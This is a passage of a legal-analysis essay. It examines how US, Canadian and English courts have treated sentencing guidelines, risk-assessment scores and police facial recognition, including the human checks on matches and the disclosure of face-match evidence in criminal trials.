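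Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000. The Guidelines in force just before his crimes gave a range of 37 to 46 months. By the time a judge sentenced him in 2010, a new version gave 70 to 87 months for the same conduct, and he received 70. Peugh argued that this violated the Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws, which among other things forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The government replied that an advisory range could not violate the ban because the judge had been free to ignore it.

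The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Peugh by five votes to four in *Peugh v. United States* (2013). Justice Sotomayor wrote that a change in the law violates the ban if it creates a "sufficient risk" of a higher sentence, and that a judge's discretion does not remove that risk. She described the Guidelines as an anchor. Psychologists use that word for a number that tends to keep people's estimates close to it once they have seen it, but she relied on court rules and national statistics, not psychological experiments.

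The rules make a sentence within the range the easiest one to impose. A judge must first calculate the range correctly, and a mistake is grounds for appeal. A judge who departs from the range must give reasons, and a larger departure needs stronger reasons. An appeal court may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, but may not presume that one outside it is unreasonable.

Sotomayor used the statistics to show that the range influenced judges, as one would expect. Since 2007, judges had sentenced above or below the range without a request from the prosecution in fewer than one case in five. When the range for an offender rose or fell, sentences did too. The government did not dispute the figures but said the totals obscured differences between crimes and between judges.

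The high rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence by itself. As Justice Thomas pointed out in dissent, the commission that wrote the Guidelines had started from 10,000 reports on what judges had done. If the ranges partly copied judges' habits, judges would often agree with them without being influenced. Sentences also changed when the ranges changed, which is better evidence, though a change in attitudes to fraud might affect both judges and the commission.

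Thomas accepted that the Guidelines influence judges, but did not think this made them a law increasing punishment. He saw them as good advice, so he considered the risk of a higher sentence to be "the risk of a more accurate sentence". Peugh's judge could still read the new range and find it persuasive, even if he had to start from the old one. Sotomayor agreed, but replied that the new range would then be one reason among many, without the procedural force of a starting point.

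*Peugh* does not automatically extend to risk scores. The government had compared the Guidelines to a policy paper, and Sotomayor answered that a judge does not err by failing to consult a policy paper and need not justify departing from one. COMPAS in Wisconsin is closer to the policy paper. *Loomis* even reverses the duty to explain, because a judge who uses a score must give independent reasons for the sentence. But legislatures can make a score harder to ignore. In *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024), the Iowa Supreme Court dealt with a statute that lists a "validated risk assessment" among the matters a judge considers when sentencing certain offenders. The more a legal system requires officials to consult a score, the more useful *Peugh* becomes to a defendant.

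### Advisory status as a defence in *Beckles*

Four years later, a challenge to the Guidelines failed because they are advisory. A judge had sentenced Travis Beckles to 30 years, the bottom of his Guidelines range, for possessing a sawed-off shotgun as a convicted felon. The range ran from 30 years to life because the Guidelines classed him as a career offender, using a definition of "crime of violence" that included any offence with "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Supreme Court had already struck down identical words in a statute as unconstitutionally vague.

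In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Beckles v. United States* (2017), Thomas, now writing for the majority, held that nobody can challenge the advisory Guidelines for vagueness. The vagueness doctrine applies to laws that define crimes or fix the permitted sentences, and the Guidelines only guide a judge's choice within limits set by Congress. He reasoned that Congress could lawfully have given judges no guidance, so it was difficult to see how guided discretion could be too vague. SCOTUSblog noted that both Beckles and the government had argued that the doctrine did apply, so the Court had to appoint an outside lawyer to argue that it did not.

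Sotomayor agreed that Beckles should lose, because official commentary expressly covered his shotgun, but she rejected the wider holding. She wrote that a defendant whose range rests on a vague rule is bargaining for a month here or there from a starting point he cannot predict. She also cited figures from Beckles's lawyers on people resentenced without the career-offender rule. All but one received a shorter sentence, and the average reduction was more than three years. These figures are more direct evidence of influence than the national totals in *Peugh* because they compare sentences for the same people. However, the lawyers who collected them represented one side, and judges may have learned new facts by the second hearing.

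The two rulings can be reconciled as law. Thomas explained that the test under the *ex post facto* ban is whether a change creates a significant risk of a higher sentence, while the test for vagueness is whether a law clearly specifies the range of penalties available. Influence is enough to violate the ban, but the vagueness doctrine applies only to rules that set limits. The rulings are harder to reconcile as accounts of how judges behave. Thomas cited his own dissent in *Peugh* to support his claim that the Guidelines do not constrain discretion. His argument that poor guidance cannot be worse than none is also doubtful, since a judge who might have reasoned well from the facts alone may start from a misleading number and never return to them.

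Even so, *Beckles* does not protect a risk score from every challenge. Thomas expressly preserved the rule in *Townsend v. Burke* (1948) that a judge violates due process by relying on "extensively and materially false" evidence to sentence a defendant who has no lawyer. A defendant may still object to false information even if the judge was free to disregard it.

### A duty of accuracy in *Ewert*

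Canada's leading case on risk scores was about whether a prison service had checked its tools. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man, had spent more than 30 years in federal custody for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada assessed him with tools that measured psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. The tools' developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

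A Canadian statute requires the Service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep the information it uses about offenders accurate, complete and up to date. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held, seven to two, that the Service had broken this duty. The Service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000 but had done no research into whether those concerns were justified, although such research was feasible.

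Staff made the decisions about Ewert. The trial judge found that they used the tools' results as one factor when they considered whether to recommend parole, set his security classification and refused him escorted absences from prison. Leaving the decisions to staff did not cure the breach, because the duty covers information that the Service uses, whether or not it determines the outcome. Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, treated the staff's use of the scores in important decisions as a reason for applying the duty.

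Staff discretion would also have been a poor remedy for this defect. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools were probably affected by cultural bias, but he could not tell whether the effect was slight or profound. Without knowing that, a parole officer was no better placed to discount a score than a Wisconsin judge reading the *Loomis* cautions. A score's consequences could also last for years. In *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015), the Federal Court trial judge compared a risk score to a branding that stays with an offender.

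The Supreme Court declared that the Service had breached its statutory duty, but it did not find that the tools were inaccurate. It rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms because he had not proved that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, that such an error had led to harsher treatment, or that using the tools on them bore no rational connection to the government's purpose.

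Justice Rowe, dissenting in part, thought the statute required only accurate records of the scores. In his view, a prisoner who objected to how the Service had reached a decision should use the grievance process or ask a court to review it. That would keep courts out of prison administration, but prisoners would have to challenge decisions one at a time, and each time the Service could reply that the score had been only one factor. Hill and Wolfe, in *Ewert v. Canada*, observe that the prison system is so opaque that outsiders glimpse how it makes decisions only through litigation of this kind.

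### Binding, influence and accuracy

A court can ask whether a risk score binds the official, whether it influences decisions, and whether someone has a duty to ensure its accuracy. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a Canadian parole officer reads a high score, distrusts it and recommends release anyway. The score did not bind the officer and may have had no influence, but the Correctional Service of Canada still had a duty to check the tool. In Wisconsin, a judge who treated even a thoroughly tested score as determinative could impose an unlawful sentence.

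Each question also requires different proof. A court can usually tell whether a score is binding by reading the rules. Under Wisconsin law, a defendant who claims a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is very difficult when the judge has listed several reasons. Peugh did not have to prove what his own judge was thinking, because figures for the whole federal system helped show a significant risk of a higher sentence. The government could still have tried to show that he would have received the same sentence under the old range. Ewert did not have to prove that a score had changed any decision. He won on the statute because the Service had known of a credible doubt about its tools for years without investigating it.

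## The officer who checks the match: Bridges and Thompson in the English courts

Like the Canadian prison service in *Ewert*, South Wales Police lost a case partly because it had not checked its technology. The 2020 case concerned cameras that scan the faces of passers-by, and the force had not found out whether the software made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities. The judges who first heard the case thought this less worrying because an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It also held that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where to use the cameras.

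The claimant, Edward Bridges, is a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff. He said the cameras had captured his face twice, on a busy shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition the following March. The force had deleted the footage by the time he sued, but it accepted for the purposes of the case that its cameras had recorded him. The lawyers told the judges that no court in the world had considered the technology.

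### From the watchlist to the street

Officers prepared a new watchlist for each deployment, mostly from custody photographs. The lists had included people wanted on warrants, escaped prisoners, suspects, missing and vulnerable people, and people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. There was no minimum level of seriousness for an offence. On Queen Street, a shopping street, the force used three lists naming 919 people. One had a single person suspected of a serious crime, another had 382 people wanted on warrants, and the longest had 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area.

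The software could scan 50 faces a second, and officers generally chose places where they could scan as many people as possible. Over about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, they may have scanned half a million faces. If a face matched nobody, the software deleted the data immediately, without any officer seeing it.

If the software found a possible match, it showed the two images to an operator, who was a police officer. Nothing more happened unless the operator decided that both images showed the same person. The operator could then alert nearby colleagues, known as intervention officers. According to the force, these officers made their own assessment and approached someone only if satisfied that this might be the person on the list. Their response depended on a colour code. Red meant an immediate response, amber meant an arrest, and green meant only identifying the person for intelligence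 purposes.

A passer-by therefore had two human checks, though they were not independent. An intervention officer heard about someone only because a colleague already believed the match was correct. Unlike the operator, however, that officer could look at the person from a few feet away and ask their name.

The cameras produced ten alerts on Queen Street. Eight were correct and led to two arrests. Two were wrong, and Haddon-Cave and Swift record that "in one of those cases there was no intervention", which implies that officers did approach the other person. The only alert at the defence exhibition correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report about the same event a year earlier. Officers told the event's commander that she was there, and the police took no further action. This is a good example of discretion, although the officers were deciding whether to act on a match they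 believed.

The force deleted the images that triggered an alert within 24 hours and the written match report after 31 days. This protects privacy, but a court hearing a complaint months later cannot compare the two images and judge whether a careful officer would have accepted them as a match.

### The "human eye" in the 2019 judgment

Haddon-Cave and Swift, sitting as the Divisional Court, dismissed all of Bridges's claims in September 2019. They relied on the operator's review at two points in the judgment. One is paragraph 33, where they describe the system. There they called the review an important safeguard because a human eye ensures that an intervention is justified, but they cited no evidence of how well operators tell faces apart.

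The officer's review mattered more to the judges' reasoning in paragraph 156, where they considered the public sector equality duty. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that the force had never considered whether its software might produce more false matches for women and minorities. His expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, explained that face recognition software can be biased if its developers train it on an unbalanced set of photographs. But Jain had no access to the training data for this product and could not say whether the software was biased.

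The judges saw no firm evidence of bias. They said the force might now wish to investigate further, and should take account of an "important failsafe" when deciding whether it needed to. The failsafe was that no officer would act against a member of the public until the operator had reviewed the match and personally judged it to be right. The judges also remarked that Jain had not said whether a human check could deal with any bias in the software.

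On this reasoning, the human failsafe gave the force a reason to worry less about whether the software was fair. The claimant's expert had said nothing about the human check, and this also counted against the claimant, even though the force had not shown that its operators could correct a biased system.

### Why the Court of Appeal rejected the failsafe

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the human failsafe was not enough to discharge the equality duty. The duty covers how a public body adopts and runs a policy, rather than how an operator handles a particular alert. The body must consider the effects on different groups before it starts and while it continues, and must look for relevant information that it lacks. Bridges complained that the force had not informed itself about possible bias, and careful checking by operators would not address that complaint.

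The judges added in paragraph 185 that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying others. They cited *R v Turnbull* (1977), a criminal case known for the warnings judges must give juries about mistaken identification. Mistakes are more likely when a witness has never seen the person before, and an operator will often know the wanted person only from a custody photograph.

This point casts doubt on the premise that an official can recognise a wrong output. It therefore applies beyond equality law, whenever the police rely on a human check to protect people from false matches. But the court gave it only as a supporting reason and had no measurements of how often operators make mistakes, which is a question for field studies.

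Even a good operator may leave a bias in place. Suppose the software wrongly flags ten white people and twenty Black people among equal numbers of passers-by. If operators catch six in every ten errors in each group, the police will stop four of the white people and eight of the Black people. The check spares eighteen people a mistaken stop, but Black passers-by are still twice as likely as white passers-by to be stopped by mistake. To remove the difference, operators would have to know about the bias and be stricter about matches for Black people.

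The force did have some figures from one of its officers, PC Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts from a year of deployments and found that 208 were false. Of the alerts for women, 82 per cent were false, compared with 66 per cent for men, partly because the software kept matching passers-by to two women with very generic features. He classed the people involved as white north European in about 98.5 per cent of the false alerts and 98 per cent of the true ones, and concluded that he had seen no bias.

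The Court of Appeal explained why this did not settle the matter. Edgell's percentages imply that about three of the false alerts involved people from other ethnic groups. Whether three is a lot depends on how many such people walked past the cameras, and nobody knew. The software had deleted the data of everyone who did not match, which protected their privacy but also removed the evidence needed to detect bias on the street. The judges said the force should have had the software tested.

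The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive. The judges called this position understandable, but said that it did not enable a public authority to meet a duty that it could not delegate. The secrecy therefore counted against the police, whereas in *Loomis* the developer's secrecy had counted against the defendant, who could not prove that his scores were wrong.

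### Who goes on the list and where the cameras go

Bridges's other main success concerned the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, not the operators. Both courts accepted that scanning a face interferes with this right even if the software deletes the data almost immediately, so the interference had to be "in accordance with the law". Lord Sumption had explained in a 2019 Supreme Court case, *In re Gallagher*, that under this requirement a measure must not give officials a discretion so broad that its scope depends in practice on their will rather than on the law.

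Haddon-Cave and Swift had found enough law in data protection legislation, a national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies. The Court of Appeal accepted much of their analysis but found two gaps, which it called the "who question" and the "where question".

One of the force's documents listed who could go on a watchlist: people suspected of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought the first three categories were objective, but that the last could cover anyone of interest to the police. Another of the force's documents left out the last category.

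The force's lawyer could not find a rule on where the cameras could go. One document recorded that the force had used them at "all event types", from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas, but it did not limit where officers could use them next. A senior officer usually approved each deployment, but the judges did not think that seniority made up for the lack of criteria. They noted, for example, that no rule required the police to have reasonable grounds to expect people on the watchlist at the chosen location.

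The national code already said that facial recognition should always involve human intervention before a decision that affects someone adversely. The framework therefore included a human check and still failed. *Bridges* is easy to misremember as a ruling for or against that check, but the five grounds of appeal had mixed results:

| What Bridges argued | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The use of the cameras was not in accordance with the law | Won | Officers had too much discretion over watchlists and locations |
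| The two deployments interfered disproportionately with private life | Lost | The effect on Bridges, and on each other passer-by in his position, was negligible |
| The force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Won | The force had wrongly assumed that it was complying with Article 8 |
| The force lacked a proper policy document on sensitive data | Lost | Both deployments took place before the 2018 Act that requires one |
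| The force breached the public sector equality duty | Won | The force had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased |

The court granted a declaration to this effect and no other remedy. It held only that the operator's review could not replace an inquiry into bias. It did not ban live facial recognition, or say that the review was useless or that the police could do without it.

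The judges' reasoning on proportionality concerned people whose faces the software scans and whose data it then deletes. They said that a negligible effect on one person does not carry more weight because many others are affected too. Someone the police stop by mistake is affected much more, but this had not happened to Bridges.

### Discretion to reject and discretion to choose

In *Bridges*, the police and the lower court offered as a safeguard the operator's discretion to reject a match and leave someone alone. The Court of Appeal saw a danger in officers' discretion to expose people to police attention by choosing whom to put on a watchlist and where to park a camera van.

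There is a sensible reason to treat discretion over matches differently from discretion over the watchlist. The worst likely result of an operator rejecting a match on a whim is that a suspect walks away, whereas police who can list anyone they choose can use the cameras to find a political opponent. But the difference is less clear than it looks, because an officer who can reject a match can also accept one, and accepting a doubtful match because the passer-by looks nervous is also an exercise of discretion.

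Limits on who can be put on a watchlist and an officer's check of each match protect people in different ways, and neither makes up for the absence of the other. Suppose an officer puts a peaceful campaigner on a watchlist out of dislike. The camera finds her, and the operator correctly confirms that she is the woman in the photograph. The check has worked as designed, but it doesn't protect her because the operator's job is to decide who she is, not whether the police had a good reason to look for her. Strict rules that confine the list to people wanted by the courts would protect her, but they would do little for a man who looks like someone properly on the list, because he depends on the officer who compares the pictures.

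### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Shaun Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that works with young people in areas affected by violence. On 23 February 2024, he walked past a police facial recognition camera near London Bridge station, and the software matched him to his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail, after an allegation that the brother had seriously injured Thompson.

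According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted whether Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to let them take his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He showed them a picture of his passport on his phone, and they ended the encounter after looking at police records about his brother.

The human check in London was weaker than the failsafe that Haddon-Cave and Swift had described in South Wales, where an officer had to believe the match was correct before anyone took any step. The London officers doubted the match but took several steps anyway. Because of their doubt, they demanded more evidence from Thompson when they could have left him alone, so he had to correct the software's mistake himself. A defender of the check could still say that it worked, since the officers did not arrest him and established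 the truth within a single encounter. But if two brothers look alike enough for the software to mistake one for the other, an officer comparing two photographs may not be able to rule out the match either.

The Metropolitan Police has since adopted a new policy, dated 11 September 2024. It requires an officer who receives an alert to consider whether something about the person, the system or the surroundings could have caused it. Officers must not approach someone automatically because of an alert, and they should not treat the alert alone as sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone. These rules improve on a mere assurance that a human is involved. However, the policy also says that, subject to the officer's assessment, the "general expectation" is that officers will approach the person, so an officer with only mild doubts could easily do so.

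According to the judgment, London's cameras produced twelve false alerts from January to 10 October 2025. The police did not engage with the person in four of these cases, so they presumably did in the other eight. Twelve cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and an engagement may be only a short conversation. But if officers approached two-thirds of the people the software misidentified, mistaken stops are rare in London more because the software is accurate than because officers check its matches.

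The software seems to have become more accurate. Between January and early September 2024, 2.1 per cent of alerts were false, or one for every 33,435 faces. In July the force raised the similarity score needed for an alert from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64. None of the 453 alerts from 11 September to the end of the year was false. The force had also commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute. According to the force, these found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender, and nobody challenged that account in court. South Wales Police had failed to make this kind of inquiry.

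### How the case became one about a policy

Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who had seen the officers stop him. The police accepted that parts of their policy were unclear and asked for time to review it. In December, after publishing the new version, they agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The claimants withdrew the part of the case about the stop and the old policy, so no judge ruled on what the officers had done.

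The remaining challenge, to the new policy, was narrow. The claimants argued that the policy lacked the "quality of law" because it left individual officers too much choice, above all over where to put the cameras. They accepted that the police had the power to use live facial recognition, and they did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached the equality duty. They relied on the right to private life and also on freedom of expression and assembly, since Carlo organises protests and said that the cameras had put her off attending some events.

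The policy allows live facial recognition only in three situations, which it calls use cases:

- **Use Case A, hotspots.** A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where either the crime rate or the rate at which crime is rising is in the top quarter for the local command area. The police can also designate hotspots for missing persons.
- **Use Case B, security operations.** The police may protect critical national infrastructure, or a public event if they have intelligence of a likely threat to public safety. They used the cameras at Heathrow Airport and the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025.
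- **Use Case C, specific intelligence.** The police may look for an eligible person whom intelligence suggests is likely to be at a particular place.

Each use case has its own rules about who may go on the watchlist. For a crime hotspot, the list can include people suspected of the main types of offence committed there. It can also include suspects in serious crimes anywhere, people wanted by the courts and certain offenders under supervision. A senior officer must authorise each deployment in writing and be satisfied that it is proportionate, considering, for example, whether it is near a clinic, school, place of worship or protest.

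### Why the policy passed

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They held that a discretion is not unlawful merely because it is broad. The rules must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, meaning those based on what Lord Bingham called "personal whim, caprice, malice, predilection". The judges contrasted the policy with the law in *Gillan v United Kingdom* (2010), which let a police officer stop and search people on a hunch, and with *Bridges*, where the force could not point to any criteria for choosing a location.

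The claimants objected that the police could identify a hotspot partly from "operational experience", which sounds like a hunch. The judges replied that the phrase refers to the force's collective knowledge, and that officers must use it to answer the specific question of whether an area's crime falls in the top quarter. That is a fair reading of the text, but the text doesn't show how often experience overrides the crime figures.

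The judges had more difficulty with the connection between the people on a watchlist and the place where the police use it. The claimants pointed out that someone who lives and offends in south-west London could be on a watchlist used in the north-east. The force conceded that serious suspects, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders did not need a link to the location. The judges thought the policy's other limits were sufficient. They added that, as long as a list can locate some people, adding other names causes "no more or less intrusion" into the rights of innocent people.

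That is true only of a passer-by who triggers no alert, and the risk of triggering one grows with the length of the list. In the laboratory results in the same judgment, the false positive rate was about 1 in 60,000 for a list of 1,000 people and 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000. London's lists averaged 15,537 names in the first eight months of the new policy, about seventeen times as many as the lists on Queen Street. Haddon-Cave and Swift had similarly said in 2019 that the make-up of the watchlist had no impact on Bridges. A broad rule about whom the police may list makes the safeguard depend more on the officer who checks the matches, so the two kinds of discretion cannot be assessed entirely separately.

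### The evidence that the court would not admit

The claimants wanted to show that the policy's limits did little in practice. They instructed Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to calculate how much of London the police could treat as a crime hotspot. He estimated 47 per cent, and access routes added another 38, bringing the total to 85 per cent. The hotspot share can be that high because an area can qualify on either its crime rate or the rise in that rate, so taking the top quarter on each measure could cover up to half of the city.

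Lindsey Chiswick, the senior official responsible for the technology, replied that Utley had counted houses, back gardens and the River Thames. The force's analysts calculated that crime hotspots covered 25 per cent of London, and that the parts of those hotspots where a camera could stand covered 7.6 per cent. Utley then limited his analysis to roads and paths and arrived at 62 per cent, including access routes. The two sides may well have been measuring different things, since 7.6 per cent of London's land could include a large share of its streets.

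The judges did not resolve the disagreement, because they refused to admit Utley's reports. He had examined only the hotspot rule, not the limits on watchlists or the need for a proportionality assessment. More fundamentally, the judges saw "no inherent link" between the area that a policy covers and its lawfulness. A clear rule covering most of a city might leave officers less room to act on a whim than a vague rule covering a single street. The claimants had not challenged the top-quarter cut-off, and although they argued that the police could choose almost any crowded place, they had not asked Utley to study crowds.

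The judges were right that a large area does not prove arbitrariness, but the figures were more relevant than they suggested. Lord Sumption's test is whether the scope of a power depends "in practice" on the will of those who use it. If a rule about location excludes only a few of the places where officers would want to go, something else must determine which street they choose. The judges said the rest of the policy does this, especially the proportionality assessment. That assessment may be careful and honest, but the police carry it out, and the court saw a blank authorisation form but no completed assessments.

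### Why practice stayed outside the case

A challenge to the quality of a written policy is about whether its rules are accessible and clear, and whether they prevent arbitrary decisions. A court can decide this by reading the rules. Evidence of what officers do is almost by definition irrelevant, because the wording is the same whether or not they follow it.

Holgate and Farbey applied this consistently. Carlo said that warning signs were inadequate and that she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces near the cameras. The judges excluded that evidence because it concerned the operation of the policy. The claimants also produced a schedule of deployments showing watchlists of exactly the same size at different locations. They argued that the police were taking one list around London in the hope of finding someone on it. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain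 the matching sizes, but said that the point, if it had any force, concerned how officers applied the policy.

The judges had good reasons for not ruling on police practice. In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body has acted within the law and leaves the merits of policing methods to the police and Parliament. The claimants had permission to argue only the grounds in their written case, which did not include a complaint about practice. Neither side had prepared the evidence needed to decide why two lists were the same size, so a finding against the police on that basis would have been unfair. Irrelevant evidence also costs money because the other side feels obliged to answer it, and the judges compared the exchange of reports between Utley and Chiswick to ping pong.

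The two cases leave open whether the human check protects people. Bridges challenged two deployments in court, but no officer had ever had to decide whether his face was a match. Officers did make that decision about Thompson, but he settled his claim before a judge could examine their decision. Neither case required an officer to explain why a match had seemed convincing, or why doubts about it had not been enough to let someone walk on. Haddon-Cave and Swift had said that anyone affected by the cameras could ask the police to justify the interference on the facts of the case. Such a claim would bring the officer's decision before a court unless the police settled it.

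### Fixed cameras and officers' phones

The judges also declined to consider how the technology might develop, including the fixed cameras that the police had recently installed in Croydon, south London, because they regarded that as speculation. Two months later the police announced that they would extend the use of fixed cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of the year. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras in a six-month pilot, which led to 173 arrests. With fixed cameras, staff can watch the feed remotely while officers on the ground approach the people the system identifies. Big Brother Watch called for a halt until Parliament had legislated. The head of the force, Mark Rowley, argued in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that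 policing would fail unless it could use technology to keep up with criminals.

Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, reported that in November 2026 the force began a six-month trial of facial recognition on 100 officers' mobile devices, so that they can identify people on the spot. Neither *Bridges* nor *Thompson and Carlo* concerned this use. With a van or a fixed camera, senior officers choose the place, the software scans everyone who passes, and someone else reviews the alert. A single officer with a phone may choose whose face to scan, judge whether the result is right and decide what to do about it.

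## A face match as a lead in US criminal trials: proof and disclosure

The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson in London could ask him who he was, but American detectives often start with a picture of a stranger and a name suggested by software. Courts review the detectives' work months later, after prosecutors have brought charges. Police and prosecutors in the United States usually call a face match an investigative lead, meaning information that may direct an inquiry but does not by itself count as an identification or as grounds for arrest.

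Because a face match is labeled a lead, detectives must look for more evidence before an arrest. At trial, the prosecution can treat the match as only a lead and leave it out of its evidence. If software leads the police to a man and a witness then picks out his photograph, the prosecutor can call the witness and never mention the software. Under standards named after the cases *Frye* and *Daubert*, judges test new scientific methods for reliability before experts may rely on them in front of a jury. A match that the prosecution does not offer as evidence does not have to pass such a test.

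### A detective's own recognition in *Reyes*

In September 2019 a security camera filmed a man stealing packages from a Manhattan mail room. A detective sent stills to the New York police department's facial identification unit, which found one possible match, a mug shot of Luis Reyes. The unit's report stated prominently that the match was only a lead and did not create probable cause. The detective pulled Reyes's police file, which had photographs showing distinctive tattoos on his forearms. After studying the photographs and watching the videos again, he concluded that Reyes was the burglar.

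In *People v Reyes*, Judge Dwyer (2020) refused the defendant's requests to exclude whatever had come from the facial recognition software and to order the police to disclose information about it. New York judges can suppress an identification that police obtained by a suggestive procedure, such as an unfair line-up, but Dwyer held that no identification procedure had taken place. The detective was watching film of the actual burglar to see whether he knew him, and nothing in the film suggested that he should. He had not witnessed the crime and was not choosing among suspects. A jury could reject his identification if it was wrong. Dwyer also saw no reason to order disclosure, beyond anything New York's discovery statute required, about software that served as "a simple trigger for investigation".

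Dwyer did not defend the technology's accuracy. As far as he knew, no New York criminal court had ever admitted a face match to prove identity, and experts did not agree that matches were reliable enough for that. He treated this doubt as a reason to keep matches from juries, but not as a reason to let the defence examine them.

His point about suggestion is not entirely convincing. The film may have been neutral, but the detective had just studied photographs of one man, whom the software had selected because he looked like the burglar. The tattoos make the identification persuasive. By Dwyer's description, the software measures the head and face, so it could not have selected Reyes for the tattoos on his forearms, and an innocent look-alike would be unlikely to have the same ones. With only the face to go on, the detective would have been repeating the software's comparison.

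A later ruling by New York's highest court may give defendants another argument. In *The People v. Farod Mosley* (Halligan, 2024), the court held that a witness who did not see the crime may identify the defendant in a video for the jury if the witness knows the defendant's appearance well enough to be reliable. A defence lawyer could argue that a detective does not gain that familiarity from a file he opened because of a face match.

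### The other faces in *Lynch*

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defence any favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, including evidence that would discredit a prosecution witness. A convicted defendant who claims that prosecutors withheld favourable evidence must show a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

Willie Lynch tried to meet that test in Florida. In late 2015 two undercover officers bought $50 worth of crack from a man who called himself Midnight, and one of them secretly photographed him with a phone. A crime analyst looked for people previously arrested at the address and for people nicknamed Midnight, but found nobody who resembled him. She then ran the photograph through a face recognition program, which searched 22 million driver's licences and more than 11 million police photographs, according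 to Government Technology's *A Florida Drug Case Could Set Precedent for Facial Recognition in Policing*. Lynch was the first result, with one star beside his picture. The analyst did not know how many stars were possible or how the program worked. She sent the officers his name, photograph and whole criminal record, and they quickly decided that he was Midnight.

Lynch's only defence was that they had the wrong man. He asked for the other photographs that the program had returned, but the trial judge thought them irrelevant. The jury convicted him without hearing from the analyst, and he received eight years. The Florida District Court of Appeal's *Lynch v. State* (2018) upheld the conviction, giving three reasons why the missing photographs did not matter:

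1. Lynch could not show that the other people resembled him, so he could not show that the photographs would have supported his defence.
2. His lawyer had not wanted to call the analyst, whose opinion that Lynch was the man in the picture would have helped the prosecution.
3. The jurors had compared the officers' photograph with Lynch himself and with confirmed photographs of him.

The first reason required Lynch to describe photographs that nobody would let him see. A judge could have looked at them before deciding whether they mattered. The second reason explains a sensible choice about a witness, but the other faces might have led the defence to another suspect whether or not she testified. The third is the best, since the jurors had a picture of the real seller. But they compared it with only one man, whom software had selected for his likeness to it, and they could not check whether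 the second person on the list looked even more like Midnight.

The judges also let the officers' identification stand. They were willing to assume that the police had used a suggestive procedure, but noted that the officers had met the seller face to face only about eight days before identifying Lynch. One officer also testified that he had seen Lynch in the area before the sale, a recollection that, if accurate, did not depend on the software.

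The digital rights group EFF compared the program with a human witness. If a witness had picked Lynch from a line-up and added that other men in it also looked like the criminal, the prosecution would have had to tell the defence. The comparison is only partly fair, because a witness who mentions a second face is expressing doubt, while a search normally returns several faces even when the first is correct. But the top candidate had only one star, on a scale that the analyst could not explain, so the defence had good reason to ask about the others. Rijock (2019), in *Court Ruling Denying Criminal Defendant Access to Nonmatches*, reported that the Florida Supreme Court decided it lacked jurisdiction to hear the case.

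### The disclosure order in *Arteaga*

Five years after *Lynch*, a New Jersey appeal court took nearly the opposite view. In November 2019 a robber struck an employee with a handgun at a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and escaped with $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all the footage to the New York police. A detective there chose a new still, searched with it, and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The New Jersey detectives put his photograph into two sets of six. The injured employee, Yennifer Vasquez-Arias, picked him from one after hesitating for more than two minutes, and the shop's manager, Judy Cardozo, picked him from the other.

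Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, version, source code and error rates, the original and edited search images, the list of candidates, and the analyst's notes and training. The prosecution handed over two, which gave the defence the first ten candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the rest. She reasoned that the software had produced "nothing more than a photograph" resembling the robber, that the witnesses' identifications supplied the grounds for arrest, and that the prosecution would not use the match at trial.

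The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) reversed her decision and ordered the prosecution to produce the other eleven items. The judges held that Arteaga needed them to challenge the witnesses and the investigation and to look for other suspects. They noted that a bad match could spoil a later identification, because it would "leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose". They also rejected the argument that the material's value was speculative, because nobody could tell whether it would help Arteaga without examining it. This reasoning answers the first of the Florida court's three reasons.

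But the same judges refused to exclude the identifications. Under New Jersey law, the test is whether the police ran the procedure fairly, which includes whether the suspect stands out from the other men in the photographs. Why he became a suspect is not relevant to that test. A jury could therefore hear from both witnesses, and the defence could use the material about the software to argue that they were mistaken.

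### When the witness chooses a look-alike

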